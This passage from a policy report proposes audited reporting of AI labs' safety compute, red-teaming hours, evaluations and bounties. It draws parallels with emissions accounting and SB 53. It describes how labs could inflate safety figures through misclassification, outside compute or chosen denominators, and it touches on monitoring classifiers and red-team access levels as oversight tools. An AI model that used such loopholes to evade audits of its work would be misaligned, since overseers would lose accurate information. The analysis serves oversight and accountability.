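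At either level of assurance, an auditor assesses whether the figure is accurate, not whether the effort behind it is sufficient, so a safety share of 0.1 percent could still receive a clean opinion.

### Greenhouse gases, a close parallel

Reporting safety compute is much like reporting greenhouse-gas emissions. Companies began publishing their emissions voluntarily, the figures cover activities they share with suppliers and partners, and the unit depends on conversions. Most large companies that report emissions use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development first published its corporate standard in 2001.

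The unit is a tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, so other gases need a conversion ratio, just as other chips do when a company counts in H100-equivalents. The UN's climate panel published figures in 2013 that count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide when comparing their warming over 100 years, but as 84 tonnes over 20 years. Both ratios are scientifically sound, but the Protocol requires the 100-year one, so neither a gas company nor a methane-capture company can choose the period that suits it.

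A company sets its reporting boundary by counting either its ownership share of each operation's emissions or all the emissions from operations it controls. Suppose it owns 40 percent of a data center that emits 100,000 tonnes a year and is operated by its partner. The company reports 40,000 tonnes if it counts by ownership and none if it counts by operational control, in which case its partner reports all 100,000. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol permits both approaches, but a company must apply the one it chooses to all its operations and disclose which it is. AI developers face a similar choice about whether to count the Amazon, Google and Microsoft machines that run their models, but no standard requires them to disclose what they chose.

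Emissions also fall into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own boilers and vehicles, scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys, and scope 3 covers everything else along its supply chain and in the use of its products. The scopes keep two companies from both counting the same tonne as a direct emission. They also show readers whether a company cut its emissions or moved them to a supplier.

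Many climate targets compare current emissions with those of a base year. A company must recalculate the base-year figure after a significant merger, sale, change of method or discovery of an error. Suppose a company emitted 100 units in the base year and later buys a firm that emitted 30 units that year. The original business now emits 90 units and the acquired one 28. Compared with the original base-year figure, emissions appear to have risen from 100 to 118. Adding the acquired firm's 30 units to the base year shows that the two businesses' combined emissions actually fell by 9 percent, from 130 to 118.

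The rule also applies to sales. A company that sells its dirtiest factory must remove that factory's emissions from the base year, or it would get credit for cutting emissions that now belong to someone else. An AI lab that bought a red-teaming firm would similarly raise its own safety effort without adding to the total, since those people were already doing the work.

Ordinary growth does not trigger a recalculation. OpenAI's 2023 pledge resembles a base-year target in this respect, because the company's later growth did not change the promised amount. But the Protocol requires a company to choose a base year for which it has verifiable data and to report that year's emissions. OpenAI named a date but never published how much compute it had secured by then.

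The Protocol has two methods for calculating emissions from purchased electricity, which give very different answers, and neither is clearly wrong. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the market-based method uses the company's contracts, including certificates it buys from wind or solar producers.

Suppose a data center uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. Now suppose the owner buys zero-emission certificates for 90 percent of the power. The other 10 percent counts at 0.45 tonnes per megawatt-hour because other buyers have claimed some of the grid's clean power, so the market-based figure is 4,500 tonnes. The owner can announce an 89 percent cut without changing how much electricity the building uses or when. Defenders of the market-based method reply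 that the purchases support clean power and that a company deserves some credit for choosing its supplier.

In 2015 the Protocol's publishers settled this by requiring both figures from companies in markets where such contracts exist. A company can still headline the lower figure, but readers can find the other. Reporting both makes the report more complicated, and many readers will never look past the headline. The numbers also need checking. As passed in 2023, California's climate law SB 253 requires large companies to obtain limited assurance on their direct and electricity emissions at first and reasonable assurance from 2030, which gives them and their auditors time to build the records.

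### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties are for "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year.

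If such a developer makes a material modification to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This partly addresses the problem of silent redefinition, because a company could not lawfully delete a material testing interval from its framework without publishing a justification. The law doesn't specify how detailed the justification must be, though, so a company might try to cover many deletions with one general explanation.

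The 30-day rule may not cover a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy, because that policy may not count as the framework. OpenAI describes its legal duties in a companion to its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

SB 53 bars the developers it covers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A false claim about the share of compute that goes to preventing catastrophes could break the law even if the company made it only in a blog post.

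An ambiguous claim is harder to prosecute. The law exempts a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. If a company reports 21 percent by counting mixed work as safety, when a stricter count would give 6 percent, its lawyers can argue that both counts were reasonable. A literally true number can still mislead, but a prosecutor would have to show what people took it to mean.

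The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $1 million every eight minutes. A finding that a company had lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to measure safety effort or get an outside audit. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but the law doesn't specify a unit for that extent. It seems a developer could report "four organizations", "22 days" or "over 1,000 hours".

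### Where the parallels fail

The biggest difference is that AI safety work has no agreed definition, whereas accountants broadly agree on what revenue is and chemists on what methane is. An auditor can check whether a lab applied its own definition correctly, but not whether the definition is the right one. In the worst case, a clean audit opinion would make a self-serving definition look official.

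Definitions are still worth having. Accounting standards contain many conventions that people chose because some rule was better than none, and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol still lets companies choose between two boundaries. A lab could similarly choose a defensible rule, publish it and keep to it. Its figures would then be comparable over time, even if comparisons between labs remained poor.

Reconciliation also works less well, because a safety share has no official figure to start from. The closest figure is the compute and infrastructure expense in a company's accounts. A lab could show how much of that expense went to R&D, and how much of the R&D portion went to safety. But spending isn't proportional to chip-hours. According to Rijo, Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than comparable compute under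 long contracts. If it cost twice as much per hour, it would account for 51 percent of the quarter's compute spending but only 34 percent of the hours. A safety team that used 3 percent of the compute budget, all on the cheaper long-contract compute, would have 4 percent of the hours.

The incentives also differ. Lower reported emissions, if accurate, mean a company has done less damage, but a higher safety share does not directly imply lower risk. A lab could raise its share just by running wasteful safety experiments.

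Few people have both the expertise and the independence to audit these figures. Accounting firms can test records and controls, so they could check whether a cluster ran for the hours in the log, but they would struggle to judge whether an experiment was safety research. ISAE 3000 allows them to bring in outside experts, but most people who understand frontier research work at the labs, used to, or hope to. Independent evaluators depend on the same companies for access to models. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they examine, but in the United States they need a license, a public board inspects their work, and investors can sue them. Someone who certified a lab's safety share today would face very few of these checks.

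## Proposals of November 2026 for audited compute accounts

An auditor can check a safety share only if the company has kept records and written down what counts as safety. In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, proposed that AI companies do both. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen published a step-by-step method.

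These researchers mainly want to slow AI development. They would cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D, but competitors won't believe a company's claim to be under the cap unless someone can check it. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, considers rules based on risk assessments ideal if governments apply them well. But it warns that such assessments are subjective, which makes the rules less robust to an incompetent or malicious government. Counting chip-hours requires less judgement, although someone still has to decide what the hours were used for.

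### From the log to the published account

Dean and Larsen want each company to log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry contains the job's GPU-hours, chip type and time window, and the person or account that ran it. For an R&D job, the company also logs the code and datasets, any AI agents the job started, and any agent that started the job. When a model answers customers or staff, the entry includes the model's name, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.

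One entry in the sample log shows why the extra fields matter. A researcher used 12,400 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to run a program called "evals.py" on a dataset called "rl-envs-v2". The program's name suggests an evaluation, but the dataset's name suggests environments for reinforcement learning, a way of training models. A reviewer who saw only the program's name could easily label the job as safety work.

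Auditors can also check some entries against each other. A monitoring job's entry identifies the jobs it monitors. In the sample, a misuse classifier has processed 41 million tokens, the same number as in one customer's entry. If the classifier's count were much lower, an auditor would know that some of the customer's traffic had gone unmonitored.

The company next converts all the hours into one unit, such as the H100-equivalent hour. Suppose it used 100,000 hours each on Nvidia H100s, Google TPUv7s and Amazon Trainium2s, and its safety team used 20,000 of the Trainium2 hours. Safety work used 6.7 percent of the raw hours. At Epoch AI's ratios of 2.3 for the TPUv7 and 0.66 for the Trainium2, it used 3.3 percent of the H100-equivalent hours (13,200 of 396,000).

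Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, so that no company could change them unnoticed. But a reader who prefers another ratio, such as one based on memory speed, would need the hours for each type of chip in each category to recalculate the share, and Dean and Larsen don't include those hours in their list of things to publish.

AI and human reviewers then classify the jobs, and the company estimates how much of its capacity was idle. Idle capacity includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. A company could hide experiments by counting them as idle capacity, but an auditor could check the idle hours against electricity bills, since busy chips draw far more power than idle ones.

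Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the account every two weeks, along with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. They recommend publishing it first in the company's SB 53 framework and moving as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial filings.

The company would also describe about 30 of its non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute under that label went to capabilities work, 30 picks would include at least one such project 96 percent of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 percent. Readers would recognize a mislabeled project only if the company described it honestly, but an auditor could compare the description with the code in the log.

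In the final step, an outside auditor verifies the account. Lifland divides this into two tasks: confirming that the compute the auditor can see was used as the company claims, and confirming that the company is using no other compute.

### One account, several safety shares

Dean and Larsen illustrate the method with the invented company that could announce 4, 6 or 8 percent for safety. They show the company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities R&D.

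| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% | about 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Even this simple account has an ambiguous entry, the 2 percent. A caption in the blog version includes it in the 19 percent for customers, but the total is then only 98 percent. On the website, the same company uses 66 percent for capabilities R&D, which is the 64 percent plus this 2 percent. The "about 1%" in the last column follows from a similar total of 20 percent.

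The company can calculate at least six safety shares from these figures.

| Counted as safety | Divided by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other R&D | All compute | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D | All compute except idle | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Other R&D | All R&D | 5.9% | 36.7% |
| Other R&D and classifiers | All compute | 8% | 22% |
| Other R&D and classifiers | All compute except idle | 8.6% | 23.7% |
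| Other R&D and classifiers | All R&D and classifiers | 11.1% | 53.7% |

If the total stays constant, the company does 2.75 times as much non-capabilities research after the change, but that research's share of R&D rises more than sixfold because capabilities R&D shrinks. A company that wanted credit for the change would choose the share of R&D as its measure. Of the 45 points that leave capabilities R&D, only 7 go to other research, and most go to customers.

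All six shares may also be too high, because "other R&D" covers any research with minimal effects on capabilities, which could include product work such as a better billing system. If product work took half of the 4 percent, safety research would get 2 percent of all compute. The account would need a separate line for safety before anyone could use it to check a safety pledge.

### The boundary between safety and capabilities

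Dean and Larsen classify work as capabilities R&D if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally for any of these purposes. They concede that a precise definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't advance capabilities much with compute it has labeled as something else.

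Westover and Sheffield try to define "capabilities activities". The definition should withstand companies' attempts to reframe their work, and limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The definition should also be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how to classify most activities, even if they disagree about how useful each activity is.

They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all these aims. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies spend their remaining compute on safety, and because serving outsiders spreads power and information about what the models can do. If the narrower definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemption for "narrow safety activities", "narrow product development" or both. But without the safety exemption, the account would contain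 no safety share, so the best definition for slowing AI down may be useless for checking a safety pledge.

Westover and Sheffield would rather mislabel harmless work as capabilities work than mislabel capabilities work as harmless. This is also the cautious choice when calculating a safety share, because it keeps mixed work from inflating the share. Anthropic followed a similar rule when it left mixed work out of its 6 percent figure.

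The rule settles many hard cases, though not always sensibly. If a team trains a model to admit when it is unsure of an answer, the model misleads people less, but customers will also find it more useful, so all of the training counts as capabilities R&D. Research that makes AI agents' work easier to check also counts as capabilities R&D if it lets the company hand more of its research to agents.

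Other work changes category after the company publishes its account. Suppose a team builds a simulated office network to test whether a model steals data, and the company counts the tests as safety research. Two months later, another team trains a new model on the transcripts. The earlier tests have now contributed to capabilities, and the company would have to restate about four fortnightly accounts. The field that records whether a model's output is used in training makes the restatement possible, but only if someone updates it.

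Overcounting capabilities work could also discourage useful safety research under a cap. If a company may use only 15 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D, mixed projects must share that 15 percent with pure capabilities research. Managers would probably cut the mixed projects first, even though some of the most useful safety research involves training large models. Safety teams could then shift toward work that is easy to classify.

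Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which keeps the classification manageable. But Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that some uses of compute contribute more to a model's capabilities than others. An experiment that uses little compute but finds a better training method may speed up progress more than a month of routine runs. An accurate account of where the compute went may therefore not show how much each use advanced AI.

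### Loopholes and the 6 percent error

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Executives might lie, or employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge. But Dean and Larsen worry most about two loopholes, outside compute and misclassification.

A company uses outside compute when it gets capabilities work done on machines that are not in its log. Suppose the invented company moves 20 of its 64 units of capabilities R&D to a contractor. The contractor runs the same experiments, but the company's account covers only 80 units. Capabilities R&D falls from 64 to 55 percent of the account, and other R&D rises from 4 to 5 percent. Lifland adds that a company could use another company's public models for its research, or have its own public models do research that it then uses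 internally.

Dean and Larsen would require companies to state that they are not doing these things. A company could then evade only by making a false statement, and chief executives and boards would probably investigate before signing.

Misclassification distorts the safety share much more than the capabilities share because the safety share is smaller. If staff mislabel 2 of the 64 units of capabilities R&D as other R&D, the capabilities figure falls by 3 percent, but the figure for other R&D rises by 50 percent.

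Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat. The 6 percent figure is a forecast, since they were proposing these audits and had no results from any. They also wrote that they had published quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail".

Their summary of the argument gives no denominator for the 6 percent. It most naturally means that up to 6 percent of the company's total compute could be in the wrong category. If so, a company that reported 15 percent for capabilities R&D might really be using 21 percent. That could be accurate enough for a cap, because 21 percent is still far below 64 percent. But a reported safety share of 4 percent would be meaningless, since the company might have used no compute for safety. If the 6 percent instead applies to each reported figure, the true shares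 would be at most 15.9 percent for capabilities and at least 3.8 percent for safety.

A trial would be a better basis for the estimate. A company could ask a few engineers to disguise a known amount of capabilities work, then measure how much of it the auditors found. The result would apply only to the tricks those engineers thought of.

### A quarter of compute at 205 points

Some people would use audited shares of compute to set a minimum for safety. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a short forum post, asks companies to commit 25% of their compute to safety once their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. The share would then rise as models improved.

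The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety accounts for roughly 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs at the low end. That is a share of construction spending, so it is little help in deciding how an AI company should divide its chips. It is more useful as a precedent for an industry surviving while spending a large share of its budget on safety.

The starting figures in the post give a trigger of about 205 ECI points. ptd considers a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance the costliest AI attack so far. It did $3 billion to $6 billion in damage when the strongest public model scored 169. The Chernobyl disaster cost about $700 billion, which is 156 times the midpoint of that range, or about 7.3 doublings. The post assumes that danger doubles with every 5 ECI points, so 7.3 doublings add about 36 points to 169.

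Small changes in these assumptions move the trigger. It would be 208 using $3 billion instead of the midpoint, or 203 using $6 billion. The assumption that danger doubles every 5 points matters more. It is based on an older finding that 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of task an AI can complete. If danger doubled every 6 points instead, the trigger would be about 213. The post calls this step "heavily simplified and inaccurate".

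The trigger also depends on which models count. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal models with its public ones from late February to late September 2026. On Anthropic's version of the index, the internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average. If a point means about the same on both scales, a company that waited for a public model to reach 205 might already be using one at 210 internally. ptd cites an estimate that AI would outperform top human experts at 210.

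A commitment would also have to name a version of the index. Epoch AI estimates the scores statistically from many benchmarks, so adding or dropping benchmarks can change a model's score even if the model has not changed.

Researchers at the leading companies are still debating what unit such limits should use. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until it had reached set milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which teaches a pretrained model to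 write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within its limit while its models became much more capable. Anthropic's narrower definition of effective compute had the same gap.

Even once the trigger is settled, "25% compute for safety" must specify what the 25% is a share of. The invented company would have to move 21 more units into safety research if the figure means a quarter of all compute, 17 if classifiers also count toward that quarter, and 13 if it means a quarter of R&D compute. If all 21 units came from capabilities R&D, 43 percent of the company's compute would still go there, whereas some rival plans would limit that share to under 20 percent. The post concedes that its demand looks like "a bad joke" compared with those plans, but argues that companies might accept it and that it would set a useful precedent.

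### Taking compute from customers or from research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. The hypothetical lab in the model starts with 50 percent of its compute in capabilities research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At these shares, the lab takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts.

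If the compute comes from customer service capacity, AI advances on the original schedule and customers get less service in the meantime. If the compute comes from capabilities research, progress slows, so safety knowledge has more time to build up before each level of capability arrives. But the world also spends more months exposed to the risks of each level, and customers wait longer for the best models.

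In Gan's main scenario, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the compute it uses, and the lab's compute doubles every six months. Suppose the lab raises safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent throughout. If the extra 20 points come from customers, they lose 44 percent of their compute. If the points come from capabilities research, its share falls from 50 to 30 percent and it runs about 23 percent slower. The endpoint then arrives after 21 months instead of 18, because the growing chip supply makes up for much of the cut.

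Gan finds that where safety research should get its compute depends on what happens to the research chips once the endpoint is reached. If customers would then get more than 63.5 percent of all compute, finishing early is valuable to them, and the compute for safety research should come from their share. If they would get less, capabilities research should contribute too. Customers' share would rise from 45 to 95 percent if they got all the research chips and stay at 45 percent if they got none. Anthropic's securities filing supports both possibilities. Gan quotes passages that describe the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" and warn that some leased infrastructure may suit its future needs poorly.

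The answer also changes if capabilities research starts with more than about 64 percent of a lab's compute, because a lab with that much research compute loses less time when it gives some up. Gan notes that in one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that this lab would lose less by taking the compute from research.

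This conclusion depends on what the 73 percent includes. Gan's model has only three uses of compute, so subtracting 5 percent for safety leaves 68 percent for capabilities research, which is above the threshold. But Dean and Larsen's invented company also uses 4 percent for safeguard classifiers and leaves 7 percent idle. Subtracting these too leaves 57 percent, and customers could again be the cheaper source. The 73 percent is also a share of spending, which may differ from the share of chip-hours. An audited account would provide the number Gan needs.

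In the model, safety research funded by customers and done mostly early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, and costs customers the equivalent of about two months of service. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14. Gan presents these figures as results of assumed risks, not as estimates of the real ones. The model also depends on a clear line between safety and capabilities research, and Gan acknowledges that the two are hard to tell apart.

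### Confidentiality and cost

The log would be far more sensitive than the published account because it would identify the company's employees, code and datasets and include many customer conversations. Lifland considers publication desirable but less necessary than verification. A company could therefore open its log to an auditor, give the full account to a regulator and publish very little. That might be enough to enforce a cap, but the public couldn't compare one company's safety share with another's.

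Publishing percentages without totals reveals little about the size of a company's fleet. Publishing them every two weeks reveals more about its activity, since competitors could see R&D's share jump when a large training run began. A three-month average would hide that timing and still be useful for a safety share. A cap needs more frequent reports, because a company could exceed it for several weeks and make up the difference later.

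Some customers' contracts forbid the company from keeping their conversations. For these customers, the log would contain the number of tokens but not the text, so an auditor couldn't see whether an apparent customer was really doing AI research for the company.

The labor looks manageable. Thirty project descriptions every two weeks come to 780 a year. At four hours each, they would occupy fewer than two full-time employees. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic, which needed similar access, took about two and a half people eleven weeks. Anthropic already plans to let outside evaluators monitor its compute allocation, so it will have to do some of this work anyway.

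Checking companies or countries that try to hide their compute would be much harder. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical tools for this are not ready. Without them, countries that agreed now to stop training would probably have to switch off their data centers and check on each other with inspectors and satellites. Auditors inside a cooperative company need much less, since they can read its log and question its staff.

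A rule that doesn't use compute shares would still require most of this effort. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a deployment lag, which would let companies use only models at least a certain number of months old for AI research. They rate a compute cap as about equally good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A lag's advantage is its simple unit, the month. But as Lifland points out, an auditor would still have to check that no internal job was running a newer model, which means accounting for all the company's compute.

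## Reporting units that leave no room for reinterpretation

An audited compute account would settle what share of a company's chips goes to safety, but red-teaming, evaluations, bounties and testing schedules need settled units too. For each unit, two people with the same records and the published definition should calculate the same figure, and the company should be unable to raise that figure without doing more of the work it describes. No unit meets the second requirement perfectly, so each needs additional figures that show when a company has raised the main figure without doing more of that work.

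Existing proposals supply many of the parts for compute and evaluations. There is much less to borrow for red-teaming and bounties.

### Compute

The natural unit for compute is the H100-equivalent hour. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* already covers research, training and inference in H100 equivalents, and Dean and Larsen suggest the same unit for companies' own logs.

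safety share = H100-equivalent hours used for safety research ÷ all H100-equivalent hours available in the same quarter

The numerator counts only hours in which a safety job was running, so reserving chips and leaving them idle doesn't raise it. The denominator includes idle hours because otherwise a company could raise the share by recording other teams' work as idle time.

The reporting boundary includes chips the company owns or rents and chips contractors run for it. Chips a cloud partner uses to sell the company's models go on a separate line. Epoch AI is still unsure whether OpenAI's published gigawatt figures include the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own products, and a separate line would have made that clear.

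Dean and Larsen's method provides the log, the sorting of jobs, the published chip ratios and the error rate. Three additions adapt it to safety pledges:

- Safety research gets its own line, apart from other research that does little for capabilities. Mixed work gets another, as do classifiers and monitoring.
- The company publishes safety's share of R&D compute next to its share of all compute.
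- It publishes the hours for each type of chip in each category, so that readers can apply other ratios.

No single ratio suits every job. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that one operation in a tensor contraction (a calculation on arrays with many dimensions) does more computation per unit of data than one in a GPU's ordinary matrix multiplication. Ratios based on memory speed are also limited, because some chips, such as those from Groq and Cerebras, don't use the kind of memory that people usually track.

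### Red-teaming

For human red-teaming, the unit is the person-hour of active testing, which covers time a tester spends devising, running or analyzing attacks. Training sessions, waiting for access and writing the final report don't count. The company breaks the total down by model version and by three levels of access. Testers with customer access face the normal safeguards and know only what the public knows. Those with informed access face the same safeguards but get extra information about them, and those with unguarded access test the model with the safeguards off.

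*AI Security Priorities (2026)* suggests that specifications for red-team exercises define the required expertise, team size, length of engagement and initial access to internal code. The exercises it describes involve trying to break into an AI lab, but the same details matter when testers attack a model. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions (2026)* sorts past exercises by duration, number of testers and whether the testers were expert red-teamers, domain experts or members of the public hired online. Its middle band for number of testers, 100 to 999, is fine for a literature review but too broad for a safety report. This report adds a new suggestion, which is to combine person-hours with access level and model version.

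Automated attempts should be counted separately. *Comparison requires valid measurement (2026)* notes that automated methods make red-teaming harder to distinguish from safety benchmarks, and examines when an attack's success rate can count as a measurement of safety. A company should publish the number of attempts, the number of distinct attack methods and the compute used by every model involved, including the attacking models.

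### Evaluations, and how labs describe them

An evaluation report needs to give the number of distinct tasks, the number of attempts per task and the token limit for each attempt. A task is distinct if it has its own question and its own test for success. The number of runs is tasks multiplied by attempts, so reporting both lets readers see whether a large total comes from many tasks or many attempts.

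The best starting point is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It sets out 28 criteria, written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A company has to report the number of tasks and, if it ran only part of a longer test, how many tasks the full test had and how it chose the ones it ran. Other criteria cover the model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the time allowed for interpreting results before release.

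Each STREAM criterion earns one point if the report satisfies it, half a point if the report meets a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. A company can withhold sensitive details without losing points if it shows them to an independent party that vouches for them. STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming. It grades only how the report describes an evaluation, so a badly designed evaluation can score full marks. Making the token limit one of the three main numbers goes a little further than STREAM's checklist.

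*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to reports that companies published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one evaluation and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any evaluation, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

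Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were unusually detailed, so typical practice was probably worse. The researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

One case shows that a test's format can determine whether a new model appears to improve on its predecessor. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version with the same name, in which the model has to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

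A much larger survey found worse gaps. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They grouped these into about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, of which 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The token limit was missing from 95.6 percent. For tests of AI agents, no combination included the evaluation's plan or limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied about 17 percent. Some of the missing settings may exist in documents that the automated collection didn't capture, but a reader who relies on the public databases can't see them.

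Official guidance is moving in the same direction. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft and recommends that evaluators who adjust a test as they go document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It does not cover red-teaming or most of the problems specific to testing agents. NIST also drafted templates for public AI documentation and took comments on them until September 16, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

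### Bounties and testing intervals

A bounty program should report the total it paid in a calendar year, the number of paid reports, and the median and largest payments. Suppose a program paid $60,000 for 20 reports, with a median of $500 and a largest payment of $40,000. The average is $3,000, but the other figures show that one payment made up two-thirds of the total and most were very small. Payments beyond the published terms, such as the extra $25,000 that Anthropic paid in 2025, should be listed separately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published some of these figures, but the combination is new.

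The units for testing intervals are calendar days and physical training compute. A company might promise a full round of tests every 90 days, or sooner if it trains a model with twice the operations of the last one it fully tested. Both parts resemble the early promises by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the second uses physical compute instead of effective compute, so nobody has to estimate an efficiency gain. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends an inclusive count of compute, which also covers reinforcement learning and the production of training data.

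Physical compute doesn't capture improvements in methods, so the 90-day calendar limit is the main constraint on how much effective compute can grow between rounds. At the growth rates in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows about 31-fold in the time physical compute takes to grow fourfold, but only about 2.4-fold in 90 days. Effective compute would have to grow roughly 280-fold a year to increase fourfold in 90 days. The compute trigger covers a sudden large training run between two scheduled rounds.

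| Quantity | Unit | Formula | Boundary | Period | Required side figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compute | H100-equivalent hour | Safety hours used ÷ all hours available, and ÷ R&D hours | Chips owned, rented or run by contractors; cloud partners' sales on a separate line | Quarter | Hours by chip type, chip ratios, idle hours, mixed work, classifiers and monitoring, error rate |
| Human red-teaming | Person-hour of active testing | Sum of testers' hours, for each access level and model version | Staff and outsiders in separate totals | First to last session, with the release date | Testers and their expertise, median and highest hours, successes and how the company defines them |
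| Automated red-teaming | Attempt (one complete conversation) | Sum of attempts, for each model version | All scripts and attacking models | Same as above | Distinct attack methods, compute used by all models |
| Evaluations | Distinct task | Tasks × attempts per task = runs | One named model version | One round of testing | Token limit, tasks left out, scoring rule, active safeguards, unfinished runs |
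| Bounties | Dollar paid | Sum of payments | Payments under published terms; extras on a separate line | Calendar year | Paid reports, median and largest payments, advertised maximum, rejected reports by reason |
| Testing interval | Calendar day; training operation | Days since the last full round; operations ÷ those of the last fully tested model | All compute spent on the model | From one full round to the next | Dates and model versions of each round |

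### Rules for every unit

Every pledge needs fixed start and end dates. A multi-year pledge also needs a milestone for each year, so that the company can't leave all the work to the end, as OpenAI's 2023 pledge allowed.

The company keeps a public change log that gives the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason for each change, including deletions. When a definition changes, the company restates its earlier figures or, if it lacks the records to do so, publishes the new figure under both definitions.

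A pledge that leaves no room for reinterpretation also names its verifier, the criteria and the level of assurance before the first report appears. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and say little about their methods. Naming them is possible, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows by linking to dated evaluations of named models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

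Definitions never cover every case, so the last rule is that the company reports the lower figure whenever the text allows two readings. Similarly, courts often read unclear contracts against the party that wrote them. The lower-figure rule and the yearly milestones are new suggestions, while the other rules adapt what accountants and emissions reporters already do.

### A compute pledge, rewritten

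Suppose a company announces, "We will dedicate 10 percent of our compute to safety over the coming years." A full version might read as follows.

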